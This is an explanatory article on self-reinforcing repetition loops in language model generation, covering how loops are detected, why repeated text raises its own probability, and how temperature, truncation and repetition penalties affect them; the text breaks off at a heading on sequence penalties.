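# Self-reinforcing fixation loops in language model generation, and how to break them

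## What a fixation loop is and how it is detected

A language model writes text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. A fixation loop is a stretch of generation in which the model's earlier output makes it more likely to continue with the same words, topic or behaviour. Researchers have described such loops since the early days of neural text generation, and current systems still produce them.

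*Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (van Strien, 2026) gives an example from optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of scanned pages into text. When OvisOCR2, an OCR model built on a language model, processed a blank page from an 1881 Russian entomology journal, it wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times. It stopped, partway through the last copy, only because it reached its output limit of 16,384 tokens. Other OCR models also get stuck in loops. In the November 2026 edition of the *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, which tests models on 2,165 expert-transcribed pages from six old natural-history volumes, 19 of 26 models did so on at least one page, and the worst did so on more than 6% of pages.

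### How a model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its context is the prompt plus everything the model has written in reply. The network uses the context to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that add up to one by exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. The software picks one token, appends it to the context and runs the network again. This cycle is called autoregressive generation.

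Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use a toy vocabulary of four words to show how a model continues the phrase "So long and thanks for". The scores for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the software picks "all", the next step starts from "So long and thanks for all", and the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77. Every choice, even a bad one, changes all later distributions.

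Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same context always produces the same continuation. Temperature, written τ, adjusts the probabilities before a random draw. The software divides every score in the list u by τ and computes softmax(u/τ). In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature of 10 brings all four words close to 0.25. As τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

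Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. Its formula is H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), where p(w) is the probability of token w and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. The distribution over "all", "the", "your" and "that" has an entropy of about 1.75 bits at a temperature of 1 and about 0.29 bits at 0.1. When entropy is near zero, one token is almost certain, so sampling hardly differs from greedy decoding. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that entropy fell abruptly toward zero where a loop began in a reasoning model, one that writes out long working before it answers.

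Inside the network, each token position has a long list of numbers called its activations. An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a query vector q for the current position, and a key vector k and a value vector v for each position it can read. The weight on position i is the softmax of q·kᵢ/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. A head that puts most of its weight on an earlier copy of a phrase therefore feeds information from that copy into the next prediction.

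A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that researchers train to rebuild each set of a model's activations from a few of the many directions it has learned. Each direction, called a feature, tends to correspond to one recognisable concept or behaviour. Activation steering adds, removes or caps a direction while the model generates. The simplest version replaces the activations h with h + cv, where v is the direction and c sets the strength. Steering does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

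### The kinds of loop and the test they share

The blank page produced a verbatim loop, in which the same token sequence repeats exactly. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which proposes a sampling rule against such loops, uses the term in the same sense. A semantic loop repeats the same idea or step in different words, and one kind of loop can turn into the other. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave the small reasoning model OpenThinker-3 1.5B a contest problem about pairing the letters A to L into six two-letter words. Under greedy decoding, the model counted the pairings correctly. It then kept rederiving the fact that each word's two letters are in alphabetical order, and finally repeated one statement of that fact endlessly.

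Duan and colleagues traced the same progression in activations. They averaged the activations of each sentence in a looping trace, sorted the sentences into 200 clusters and followed the order in which the clusters appeared. The order became periodic while the sentences still differed in wording, so software that compares strings would find no repetition at that stage.

Topic fixation is a still looser form of repetition, in which the model keeps returning to one subject without any need from the task, possibly with new sentences and facts each time. Agents, which are models that call external tools, can also repeat actions, such as a search or a failing command. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, argue that studies need separate definitions for repeated tool calls and repeated sentences, even if one mechanism contributes to both. The choice of definition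 greatly affects what is counted. According to Wu and colleagues, Xiaomi's count of repeated calls by its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model includes only calls with the same tool name and arguments within a single response, so an agent that made the same useless call once per turn would score zero.

All these cases are loops because the earlier output itself raises the chance of more of the same. Let c be the prompt, y the model's output so far, and y′ the same output with the repeated item replaced with something comparable. There is a loop if, with the model held fixed, the item is more probable after c and y than after c and y′. This comparison is easy to run for exact text. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which covers another family of OCR models, treats the rising probability of an already repeated token as the mark of a degenerate output.

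Much repetition has other causes. A user may ask for it, or an outside intervention such as steering may push the model toward a subject at every step. On the blank page, three other models wrote the same fox sentence once and stopped, so the first copy looks like a common response of such models to empty input, and only the other 1,489 copies need a loop to explain them. Pipis and colleagues tested whether a loop depends on the model by taking OpenThinker's text up to the start of its final loop and having QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs were used to train OpenThinker, continue it under greedy decoding. QwQ-32B made substantial progress and did not get stuck, so the text alone was not enough to cause the loop.

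A second OpenThinker trace is harder to classify. The model repeatedly misapplied the test for divisibility by 11 in the same way, reached a contradiction and started over. The failed attempts in its context may have made the mistake more likely. The model may also have made the mistake on every fresh attempt, in which case the repetition shows a stable error without reinforcement. Deleting the earlier attempts and measuring how often the mistake returns would distinguish these explanations.

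A word's frequency alone does not establish a fixation loop. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced much of the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The cause was reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred outputs. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. As mentions rose in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

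OpenAI describes a feedback loop that runs through successive rounds of training. Rewarded outputs contained the word, some of those outputs became training data, and the next model used the word more. Each round changes the weights, whereas in a fixation loop only the context changes, and one user's conversation is not part of another's context. A first mention of a goblin may also make a second more likely within the same conversation, but OpenAI's figures count mentions across responses, so they do not measure this effect.

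### Detection rules and their errors

Most detectors measure how repetitive the output is without testing causation. The most common rule counts n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens. Pipis and colleagues label a response as looping if some 30-gram appears at least 20 times. If each of the nine words in the fox sentence is one token, a 30-gram covers three copies and the first three words of a fourth. It therefore appears k − 3 times in k consecutive copies, so the rule flags the response at the 23rd copy. A smaller n would catch the loop sooner but would also flag more stock phrases.

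The type-token ratio is the number of distinct tokens divided by the total number of tokens. The fox sentence has eight distinct words ("the" occurs twice), so one copy scores 8/9, or 0.89. Four copies score 8/36, or 0.22, and 23 copies score 0.04. The ratio also falls as ordinary prose gets longer, because common words recur, so a fixed threshold makes sense only for texts or windows of similar length.

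The compression ratio is the size of the text after lossless compression divided by its original size. A compressor replaces a repeated passage with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so looped text shrinks a lot. The last 500 bytes of the fox output compressed to about 58, a ratio of 0.116. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ratios and records a loop only if both fall below set thresholds and the run has used at least 2,480 of its 2,500 permitted tokens. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) measures coverage instead. Its algorithm finds the most frequent n-gram at every length from 4 to 16 tokens, takes the most common distance between occurrences as the length of the cycle, and computes how much of the text the resulting segment covers. The fox sentence covers all of its output, while a name that recurs at irregular intervals through a report covers little of the report.

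In van Strien's large-scale test, the compression rule flagged any output of at least 3,000 characters whose last 500 characters had a compression ratio below 0.3. The rule used only the end of the output because a page often begins with a correct transcription and loops afterwards. It caught 736 of 749 looped pages and wrongly flagged 51 of about 40,000 normal ones. These figures somewhat overstate the rule's accuracy because van Strien chose the thresholds on the same pages. With thresholds chosen on all models but one and applied to the model left out, the rule caught 99.6% of loops and raised 143 false flags.

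The compression test wrongly flagged a correctly transcribed index from a 1907 bird book, whose ending compressed to a ratio of 0.228 because it had so many dots between entries and page numbers. It also wrongly flagged tables with empty cells. The test misses a model that counts upward forever, because the new number on each line changes the text just enough to avoid detection.

Counting repetitions is awkward for human judges too, because a legitimate search through cases also looks repetitive. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, had a language model label long responses using a useful test, which is whether deleting every occurrence but the first would remove information that the task needs. It would if the lines check candidates 41, 42 and 43 in turn, but not if they recheck values already covered.

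Many pipelines use a cruder signal, which is whether the output hit the token limit. Pages that hit the limit all have the same token count, so van Strien could find them by looking for a shared maximum within a batch. This found all 768 such pages with no false flags. However, a page can hit the limit without looping. On the leaderboard's books, nearly all the pages that hit the limit were loops, because the limits were far above the length of a real page. On historical newspapers, loops accounted for less than half of the 190 pages that reached a limit of 16,384 tokens. The other pages held so much print that a full transcription could not fit, so they call for a higher limit, whereas a loop calls for a retry or a different model.

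De Negri and colleagues worked under conditions closer to the books. Human reviewers read 1,024 responses from three small open models that had reached a limit of 4,096 tokens, and 1,001 of them were loops. Reaching the limit was a reliable symptom of looping for those models and prompts, but it may not be for others. Their labels also miss some loops, because a response that loops for a while and then ends by itself counts as healthy. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) likewise counts a response as a loop only if its text recurs and it reaches the limit. It has a separate label for excessive reconsideration without repeated wording, and some traces under that label may well be semantic loops.

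A detector meant to interrupt a loop must also fire early, so it matters where the loop is said to start. Loop onset is the point where the material begins to repeat, which in the fox output is the start of the second copy. De Negri and colleagues place it one cycle earlier, at the start of the first copy. They set each detector's threshold so that about 5% of healthy responses would trigger a false alarm. At that threshold, a rule that counts repeated n-grams caught 99% of loops in Apertus-8B but 81% in Llama-3.1-8B, and a rule based on low entropy caught 100% and 84%. Both usually fired after the onset, because text shows repetition only once the first cycle is complete, and the model's confidence rises only as tokens begin to match the previous cycle.

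Probes, simple classifiers that De Negri and colleagues trained on the models' activations, did better. The first alarm came before the onset in 66% of the loops they flagged for Apertus, 59% for Llama and 26% for Mistral-7B. Over all flagged loops, the median lead was 172 tokens for Apertus and 137 for Llama. The probes may have succeeded partly by detecting how long a response had run, because loops in Apertus and Llama usually start at lengths where a healthy response has already ended. On kinds of prompt absent from the training data, the share of flagged loops detected before onset fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

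## How repetition raises its own probability

When a sentence appears twice in a row, a third copy becomes more likely, and each further copy usually adds to the effect. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this self-reinforcement effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*; before that, there were only scattered observations of it. They wanted to explain why a model they had trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia text with over 100 million words, got stuck repeating itself under greedy decoding, even though consecutive repeats of a sentence make up only about 0.02% of that collection. After a passage about a lunar crater, the model wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" again and again.

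### What each copy adds

Xu and colleagues tested a model with 16 layers and 750 million parameters. They placed up to 100 copies of a sentence in the context by hand and recorded the probability the model assigned to each token of the next copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They used three sets of 1,000 sentences, one from Wikipedia, one from books, and one made of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

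*Learning to Break the Loop* explains in its appendix that loops that arise naturally often contain stray tokens or small changes, which spoil a token-by-token comparison. Copying a sentence by hand avoids this problem and also shows whether the effect occurs only with sentences the model would have written itself.

The paper computes three metrics for the nth repeat of a sentence. TPₙ is the average probability of its tokens. IPₙ is the share of its tokens that are more probable than they were in the first occurrence. WRₙ, the "winner rate", is the share that meet that condition and are also the most probable next token, so greedy decoding would choose them.

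With one earlier copy in the context, IP was already above 90% in all three sets, including the random tokens. All three numbers then rose almost without interruption before levelling off. They rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences from Wikipedia and books, which started out more likely than the random strings. Real sentences differ from random strings in many ways, so the team also split the Wikipedia sentences into five equal groups by starting probability. The more likely groups again reached higher TP and WR. Greedy decoding favours likely sentences, so it tends to produce those that reinforce most strongly. The probability of "located" also rose with almost every copy in the crater loop, which the model produced unaided.

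This behaviour is less strange than it seems from the 0.02% figure, which measures how often a sentence is followed by its copy. A model deep in a loop is predicting what follows fifty copies, and a person who had read the same line fifty times would also expect it again. Pipis and colleagues point out that a model could learn this expectation from a few heavily repetitive documents in its training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words earlier, but they did not look for the mechanism inside the network. They also devised DITTO, a training method that makes the probability of repetition fall with each copy.

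Later work found the effect in many other models. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) tested two families of models, including versions of OPT with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and found that ten repeats clearly raised a sentence's probability in every model. Repeating a single token in otherwise different text was enough to start the rise. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended the measurements to 200 copies in eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using English and Chinese sentences. They report log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability of the token that continues the loop. The log-odds rose steeply over the first few copies and, in most models, kept rising slowly afterwards. After 200 copies, the typical value ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B, where q is 0.9975, to 18 in Gemma-2-9B, where all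 other tokens together have a probability of about 1 in 66 million.

Experiments with hand-made copies show what happens once repetition exists, but not how often a model produces that repetition itself. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) measured the effect in text that models generated normally. The effect was strong under greedy decoding and much weaker under random sampling, which often moves away from a sentence before copies accumulate.

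### The chance of leaving a loop

Suppose a loop repeats a cycle of L tokens, and sampling picks the token that continues it with probability q at every step. The model completes another cycle only if all L choices go the same way, which happens with probability Q = qᴸ. It completes at least m more cycles with probability Qᵐ. Adding these probabilities for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the expected number of further cycles:

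Q + Q² + Q³ + … = Q/(1 − Q) = qᴸ/(1 − qᴸ).

If each token continues the loop with probability q, a ten-token cycle repeats on average about 0.5 more times at q = 0.9, 9.5 more times at q = 0.99 and 99 more times at q = 0.999. Raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 would hardly matter for a single prediction, but it makes the loop about ten times as long.

The calculation stays exact when the probabilities vary. As long as the loop continues, the context is a known text, so each step has a fixed probability that can be computed in one pass through the model. Chen and Wang prove that, under any sampling rule, the probability that a loop survives several cycles is the product of its survival probabilities for each cycle. In one check, the formula gave a survival probability of 0.786 and repeated sampling gave 0.789.

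The probability that a loop survives another cycle is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the least certain token matters most. If all ten tokens in a cycle have probability 0.999, the expected number of further cycles is about 99. If one of them has probability 0.8 instead, the expected number is under 4. An average such as TP can hide that one uncertain token. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, therefore tracked the smallest logit gap in each cycle, where the gap is a loop token's lead in score over its best competitor. Farid ran the small models GPT-2 and Pythia-160M on 40 prompts under greedy decoding, and each fell into a loop on 37 of them. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At a temperature of 1, these gaps make the loop token about 1.4, 10 and 38 times as likely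 as its nearest competitor.

With this kind of growth, the first few cycles are decisive. The table shows 1,000 imaginary runs that have just entered a ten-token loop, with q rising in each cycle.

| Cycle | Probability per token | Chance of completing the cycle | Runs still looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 35% | 349 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 60% | 209 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 82% | 171 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 90% | 154 |
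| 5 | 0.995 | 95% | 147 |

If q then stays at 0.999, the 147 remaining runs complete another 99 cycles each on average. These runs produce about 93% of all the repeated text, although 85% of the runs escaped within five cycles.

Breaking a loop early also takes a smaller logit penalty. Subtracting 2.2 from the logit of every loop token divides its odds by nine. At q = 0.9, this lowers each loop token's probability to 0.5, and the chance of another ten-token cycle falls to 0.1%. At q = 0.999, the same subtraction lowers the probability only to 0.991, and the loop completes its next cycle 91% of the time.

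With no limit on length, some loops would never end if the chance of escape shrank quickly enough. Chen and Wang show that, under plain random sampling, this happens if and only if the escape chances for all future cycles add up to a finite number. If the chance in cycle n is 1/n², counting from n = 2, half of all loops last forever. If it is 1/n, every loop eventually ends, but one in N survives through cycle N.

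Farid found that the gaps in GPT-2 and Pythia level off, which makes escape certain in the long run. In Chen and Wang's newer models, most curves were still rising slowly at 200 copies. This difference matters little in practice because real outputs have a length limit. After 200 copies, the median chance of escape per cycle was 10% in Llama-3.2-3B but only about 0.016% in Qwen3-8B. If that chance stayed constant, Qwen3-8B would take about 6,300 more cycles to escape, on average.

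When the chance of leaving a loop is this small, a model may never leave it in practice. Chen and Wang asked for 360 structured outputs, such as tables and lists, at a temperature of 0.6, with no tokens excluded from sampling. Qwen3-4B looped until it reached the 3,000-token limit in 53 cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 40. Sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens can remove every token that would end the loop.

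### What falling entropy shows

When a loop makes the next token nearly certain, entropy is low. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.999 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, entropy cannot exceed about 0.03 bits. Low entropy does not show that the model is looping, because a token can be nearly certain without repeating earlier text.

Near-certainty about the next token helps keep a loop going, since it leaves sampling few chances to depart from the repeated text, but it does not necessarily start the loop. Pipis and colleagues found that the next-token distribution looks fairly normal when a loop begins and becomes more concentrated as the text repeats. In reasoning models, Duan and colleagues found a cluster of high-entropy words, such as "But" and "Wait", just before sentences began to repeat. In those cases the model was uncertain about how to continue, and the low entropy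 came afterwards.

Confident, correct text also has low entropy. In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), Yang, Li and Holtzman measure confidence with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token in natural-log units. A branching factor of 2 means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. They compare three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science and engineering questions. The base model, which had no training to follow instructions, had a branching factor of 1.35 and answered 54% correctly. For the instruction-tuned version the figures were 1.31 and 63%, and for a version trained to reason at length they were 1.23 and 66.3%. Lower entropy went with better answers here, as one would expect when each question has a single right answer.

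Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually falls as a response proceeds, in both base and instruction-tuned models, and even when the prompt is a string of random characters. Instruction tuning lowered it throughout the response, typically by a factor of two to five, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start. To find out why it falls, the researchers replaced the beginning of the context with an equally long block of random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at that point and then generally declined again. They conclude that conditioning on its own growing output narrows a model's options.

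Random tokens, however, differ from a model's own output in both source and coherence. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) separates these two differences by using coherent text from other models. Instruction-tuned models had lower entropy when reading their own text than when reading other models' text, though the effect was much weaker in a base model. The paper's hypothesis is that a model compares each incoming token with its earlier prediction and becomes more confident when the tokens hold few surprises. In the same paper, entropy also fell as the base version of Llama-3.1-70B generated text at low temperature. Such text often repeats itself, so the fall could reflect loops as well as a more general narrowing of the model's predictions.

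The branching factor does not measure loops directly. It doesn't depend on which tokens the model generates, so an orderly proof and a repeated sentence can receive the same score. It is also an average, so it doesn't show where in the text the model had more options. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two-token texts have a branching factor of 2 whether there are two equally likely options at each step or four at the first step and only one at the second. A response that starts with real uncertainty and then gets stuck could therefore score the same as one with moderate uncertainty throughout. Their results also show that narrowing is common in ordinary responses, most of which never loop, so a loop requires something more, such as the copying that Xu and colleagues measured.

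### Loops as attractors

Some researchers describe generation as a dynamical system, a state that changes step by step under a fixed rule. In this view, a loop is an attractor, a pattern that generation tends to reach from many starting points and then stay in. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2025) describes degenerate text as a sudden collapse onto an attractor with fewer dimensions.

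Each position in a text can be represented by a list of the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. S(ε) is the share of pairs of positions whose lists lie within a distance ε of each other. If S(ε) grows roughly in proportion to εᵈ, the exponent d is the correlation dimension. A low value means that the model's predictions keep returning close to earlier ones. A perfect cycle of identical predictions would have dimension zero, because the share of exact returns stays the same however small ε becomes.

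Long philosophy articles had an average dimension of 6.27, and artificial repetitive patterns had 1.83. In a second test, GPT-4o wrote normal, repetitive, incoherent and bland answers to twenty questions, and Falcon3-10B scored them. Repetitive answers had a dimension of 3.80, against 5.04 for normal ones. Their perplexity, which is low when each token is easy for the model to predict, was 1.25, against 10.79 for normal answers. A low dimension does not identify a loop by itself, because incoherent answers had a dimension of 3.96, almost as low as the repetitive ones, despite a perplexity of 13.24.

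Correlation dimension comes closer to measuring loops than the branching factor does, because it records returns to similar predictions. But most of the repetitive text in these tests was written on purpose, not generated by models that had got stuck. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also tested generated text by having models continue a list of random names. The output's correlation dimension ranged from 3.54 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 8.89 for Yi1.5-34B. They did not count loops or establish whether earlier output had caused the low scores.

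Random sampling always leaves some chance of escaping the collapse if every token remains available, so Du and Tanaka-Ishii's description of it as generally irreversible is too strong for this kind of sampling. In an example from Farid, GPT-2, sampling at a temperature of 0.55, entered two loops and left each after more than a hundred tokens.

Farid compares such a loop to a particle in a well that deepens while the particle sits in it. The logit gap Δ plays the part of the well's depth, and the temperature τ supplies the random jolts. When the chance of leaving is small, it is about m·exp(−Δ/τ) per cycle, where m is the number of equally good exits. Half of all loops survive N cycles when N times this chance equals ln 2, which gives a temperature of

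τ = Δ/ln(mN/ln 2).

With one exit and a gap that has settled at 3.6, this temperature is 1.35 for 10 cycles, 0.72 for 100 and 0.49 for 1,000. A loop that looks inescapable in a short output may therefore end in a longer one at the same temperature. In Farid's tests over 4 to 256 cycles, the temperatures from a fitted version of this model differed by a median of 9% to 25% from those computed using all the logits.

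The word "attractor" needs a qualification here, because a language model, unlike a pendulum, never returns to exactly the same state. Its state includes its whole context, which grows with every token, so only the recent text repeats. The fiftieth copy of a sentence follows forty-nine others, and those earlier copies make another one more probable.

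## Sampling rules that make loops less likely

Earlier copies of a phrase affect the output only through the next-token distribution. A sampling rule, which determines how the software picks a token from that distribution, can therefore weaken a loop without changing the model. Research on such rules grew quickly after Holtzman and colleagues described "neural text degeneration" in 2019. According to Pipis and colleagues, that work drew wide attention to the repetitive text that low temperatures and beam search produce. Beam search tracks several continuations at once and favours the most probable. Holtzman's group proposed top-p sampling as a remedy for the repetition.

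A two-token example shows how the main rules differ. Suppose a model in a loop gives a probability of 0.99 to the token that continues the loop and 0.01 to the only alternative, which would end the loop and has not yet appeared in the text. The loop token's logit is then higher by ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6.

### Temperature

A temperature of 2 halves this gap to 2.3 and lowers the loop token's probability to about 0.91. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap to 9.2 and raises the probability to about 0.9999. If a ten-token cycle has this distribution at every step, the expected number of further cycles is about 980 at a temperature of 0.5, 9.5 at 1 and 0.6 at 2.

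Very low temperatures can reduce accuracy by causing loops that keep a model from reaching an answer. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on problems from two mathematics competitions. Greedy decoding solved 30.6% of the problems, while the best-performing sampling rule solved about 40% at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.3. On this test and a similar one, 50% to 61% of the greedy attempts ended in a loop.

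High temperatures cause a different problem because they flatten the distribution at every step, including steps where only one token is right. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) measured the effect in thirteen models with up to 12 billion parameters. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, by 17 to 38 percentage points in six of the models and by at most 10 in the other seven. In the six fragile models, the lost accuracy came from outputs that ran to the token limit or never stated an answer, not from an increase in wrong answers.

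### Truncation: top-k, top-p and min-p

Truncation rules discard unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the remaining probabilities so they add up to one. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps tokens in order from the most probable until their total probability reaches p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

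In the example, the loop token has a probability of 0.99, so top-p at 0.95 keeps only that token and raises its probability to 1. Min-p at 0.1 has the same effect, because it removes tokens with a probability below 0.099. Top-k at 50 would keep both the loop token and the alternative. Chen and Wang call a position locked when only the loop token is left. They prove that, for any p above one half, top-p locks a position exactly when the loop token's probability is at least p.

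A loop cannot end if every position in its cycle stays locked. In Chen and Wang's tests with hand-made copies, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, stayed locked throughout the last ten copies with top-p at 0.9, compared with none without truncation.

Truncation explains only part of the looping in the generated tables and lists. Without it, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B still often looped to the length limit, 53 and 40 times respectively. The default settings, which add truncation at the same temperature, raised those counts only to 59 and 54. Raising the temperature to 1 without truncation lowered them to 24 and 0, but Llama then produced 47% of the requested items, compared with 66% under its default settings.

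Truncation had a larger effect when Roush and colleagues forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens of fiction at temperature 1. Under top-p, min-p and three similar rules, 95% to 100% of the texts ended in a loop, compared with 41% without truncation. Forced writing exaggerates the problem because the models could not stop when the story was finished. When they could stop and were asked to continue each time they did, the loop rate under top-p fell to 50%.

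The order of temperature and truncation also matters. Many programs apply temperature first, while llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, truncates first by default. In the example, applying a temperature of 2 first lowers the loop token's probability to 0.91, so top-p at 0.95 keeps the alternative. If truncation comes first, top-p removes the alternative before temperature can raise its probability.

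Applying temperature first also lets in thousands of poor candidates. At one step of a story by Llama-3.1-8B, Roush and colleagues found that top-p at 0.9 kept 4 tokens at a temperature of 1 and 51,845 at a temperature of 2. With top-p, a coding agent based on Qwen3.5-9B fixed 36 of 100 real software issues at a temperature of 1 and none at 2, because stray characters made its commands unreadable. A rule called top-nσ avoids this problem by keeping only tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit. Raising the temperature shrinks the gaps between logits and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the set of tokens stays the same. With top-nσ, the agent fixed 36 issues at a temperature of 1 and 51 at 2.

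Because strict truncation can lock a model into a loop, Roush and colleagues also tested a rule that always keeps at least two tokens. In forced fiction at a temperature of 2, the rule cut the loop rate under top-nσ from 75% to 2% without lowering the quality score. It hurt coding agents, which often need one exact token. Their badly formed commands rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per run.

### The dispute over min-p

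*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p to keep text coherent at high temperatures. In a sentence about rainbows, the model gave the next word "light" a probability of 98.3%. A temperature of 3 cut this to 34.4%. Min-p then removed every option except "light" and "sunlight", which raised "light" to 80.9%. At a temperature of 1.5, Mistral 7B scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. At a temperature of 0.7, top-p scored slightly higher, at 36.1% to 35.2%.

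The paper also claimed that human judges consistently preferred min-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the data and found that the published analysis had left out a third of the scores. Min-p did significantly better than the other rules in five of their twelve comparisons at the usual 5% level, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. They then tested nine models on GSM8K, in base and instruction-tuned versions, and tried the same number of settings for each rule. Min-p's best scores were largely indistinguishable from those of the other rules. They accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, where overall performance is worse.

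La Rosa's results support both sides. In six models that coped well with higher temperatures, no truncation rule clearly improved accuracy at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, and the largest measured gain was 3.3 points. In the fragile models, every truncation rule helped at 1.3, and the best one brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. The tests used only 50 questions per task, so they could have missed small gains at normal temperatures. Roush and colleagues, who include three of min-p's inventors, also found little difference between the rules at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, their Qwen3.5-9B agent fixed 16 issues with min-p and none with top-p, but it had fixed 35 with min-p at a temperature of 1.

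Min-p therefore has an advantage at temperatures high enough to do harm, but little or no advantage at lower ones. Accuracy scores are not enough to determine how well it prevents loops. Once a loop is strong, min-p removes the tokens that could break it, just as top-p does.

### Penalties on repeated tokens

A penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The repetition penalty divides a positive logit by a number θ and multiplies a negative one by θ. In the example, its effect depends on the values of the logits, although softmax uses only the gap between them. The table shows the effect of θ = 1.3 on three pairs of logits that all give the loop token a probability of 0.99.

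| Loop token's logit | Alternative's logit | Loop token's probability after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.6 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 15.4 | 0.49 |

*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) shows that this is a practical problem. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, and different models place their logits at very different levels, so the same θ is weak on one model and strong on another. Hollows ran each of five models twice with θ = 1.3, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Between 58% and 96% of the greedy tokens differed between the two runs.

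Frequency and presence penalties avoid this dependence by subtracting a fixed amount. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the combined formula:

z′ = z − α · (number of earlier uses) − β · (1 if the token has appeared, otherwise 0).

Here z is the token's logit, α is the frequency penalty and β is the presence penalty. A presence penalty of 1 lowers the loop token's probability in the example from 0.99 to 0.973. Top-p at 0.95, if applied next, still removes the alternative, so the penalty has no effect. A frequency penalty of 0.5 subtracts 2 from the logit after four uses and 5 after ten, which lowers the probability to 0.93 and then to 0.40. The alternative survives top-p in both cases.

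Chen and Wang prove more generally that a penalty with an upper limit cannot unlock a strong enough loop, while one that keeps growing eventually will, as long as unused tokens keep some minimum share of the probability. Software often limits the penalty by counting only recent text. llama.cpp counts over the last 64 tokens by default. In a 20-token cycle, a token that occurs once per cycle appears at most four times in that window, so a frequency penalty of 0.5 never exceeds 2. In ten of Chen and Wang's eleven models, this setting left 56% to 99% of repeated passages locked. Counting over the whole context left none locked in the last ten copies.

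Stronger penalties do more damage because they suppress tokens the output may need to repeat, such as a name, a column separator or a closing bracket. Hollows asked a 7-billion-parameter coding model for data in JSON, a format full of repeated quotation marks, commas and brackets. Valid outputs fell from 97% without a penalty to 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. The share of programming problems the model solved fell from 59% to 47% even at 1.1, which is the default in Ollama, another program for running models locally.

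A repetition penalty can also corrupt ordinary phrases. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a penalty of 1.3 turned the refusal "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". The penalty also produced runaway text on one programming prompt, where 22 of 30 outputs ran to the maximum length as their syntax broke down.

### Penalties on repeated sequences

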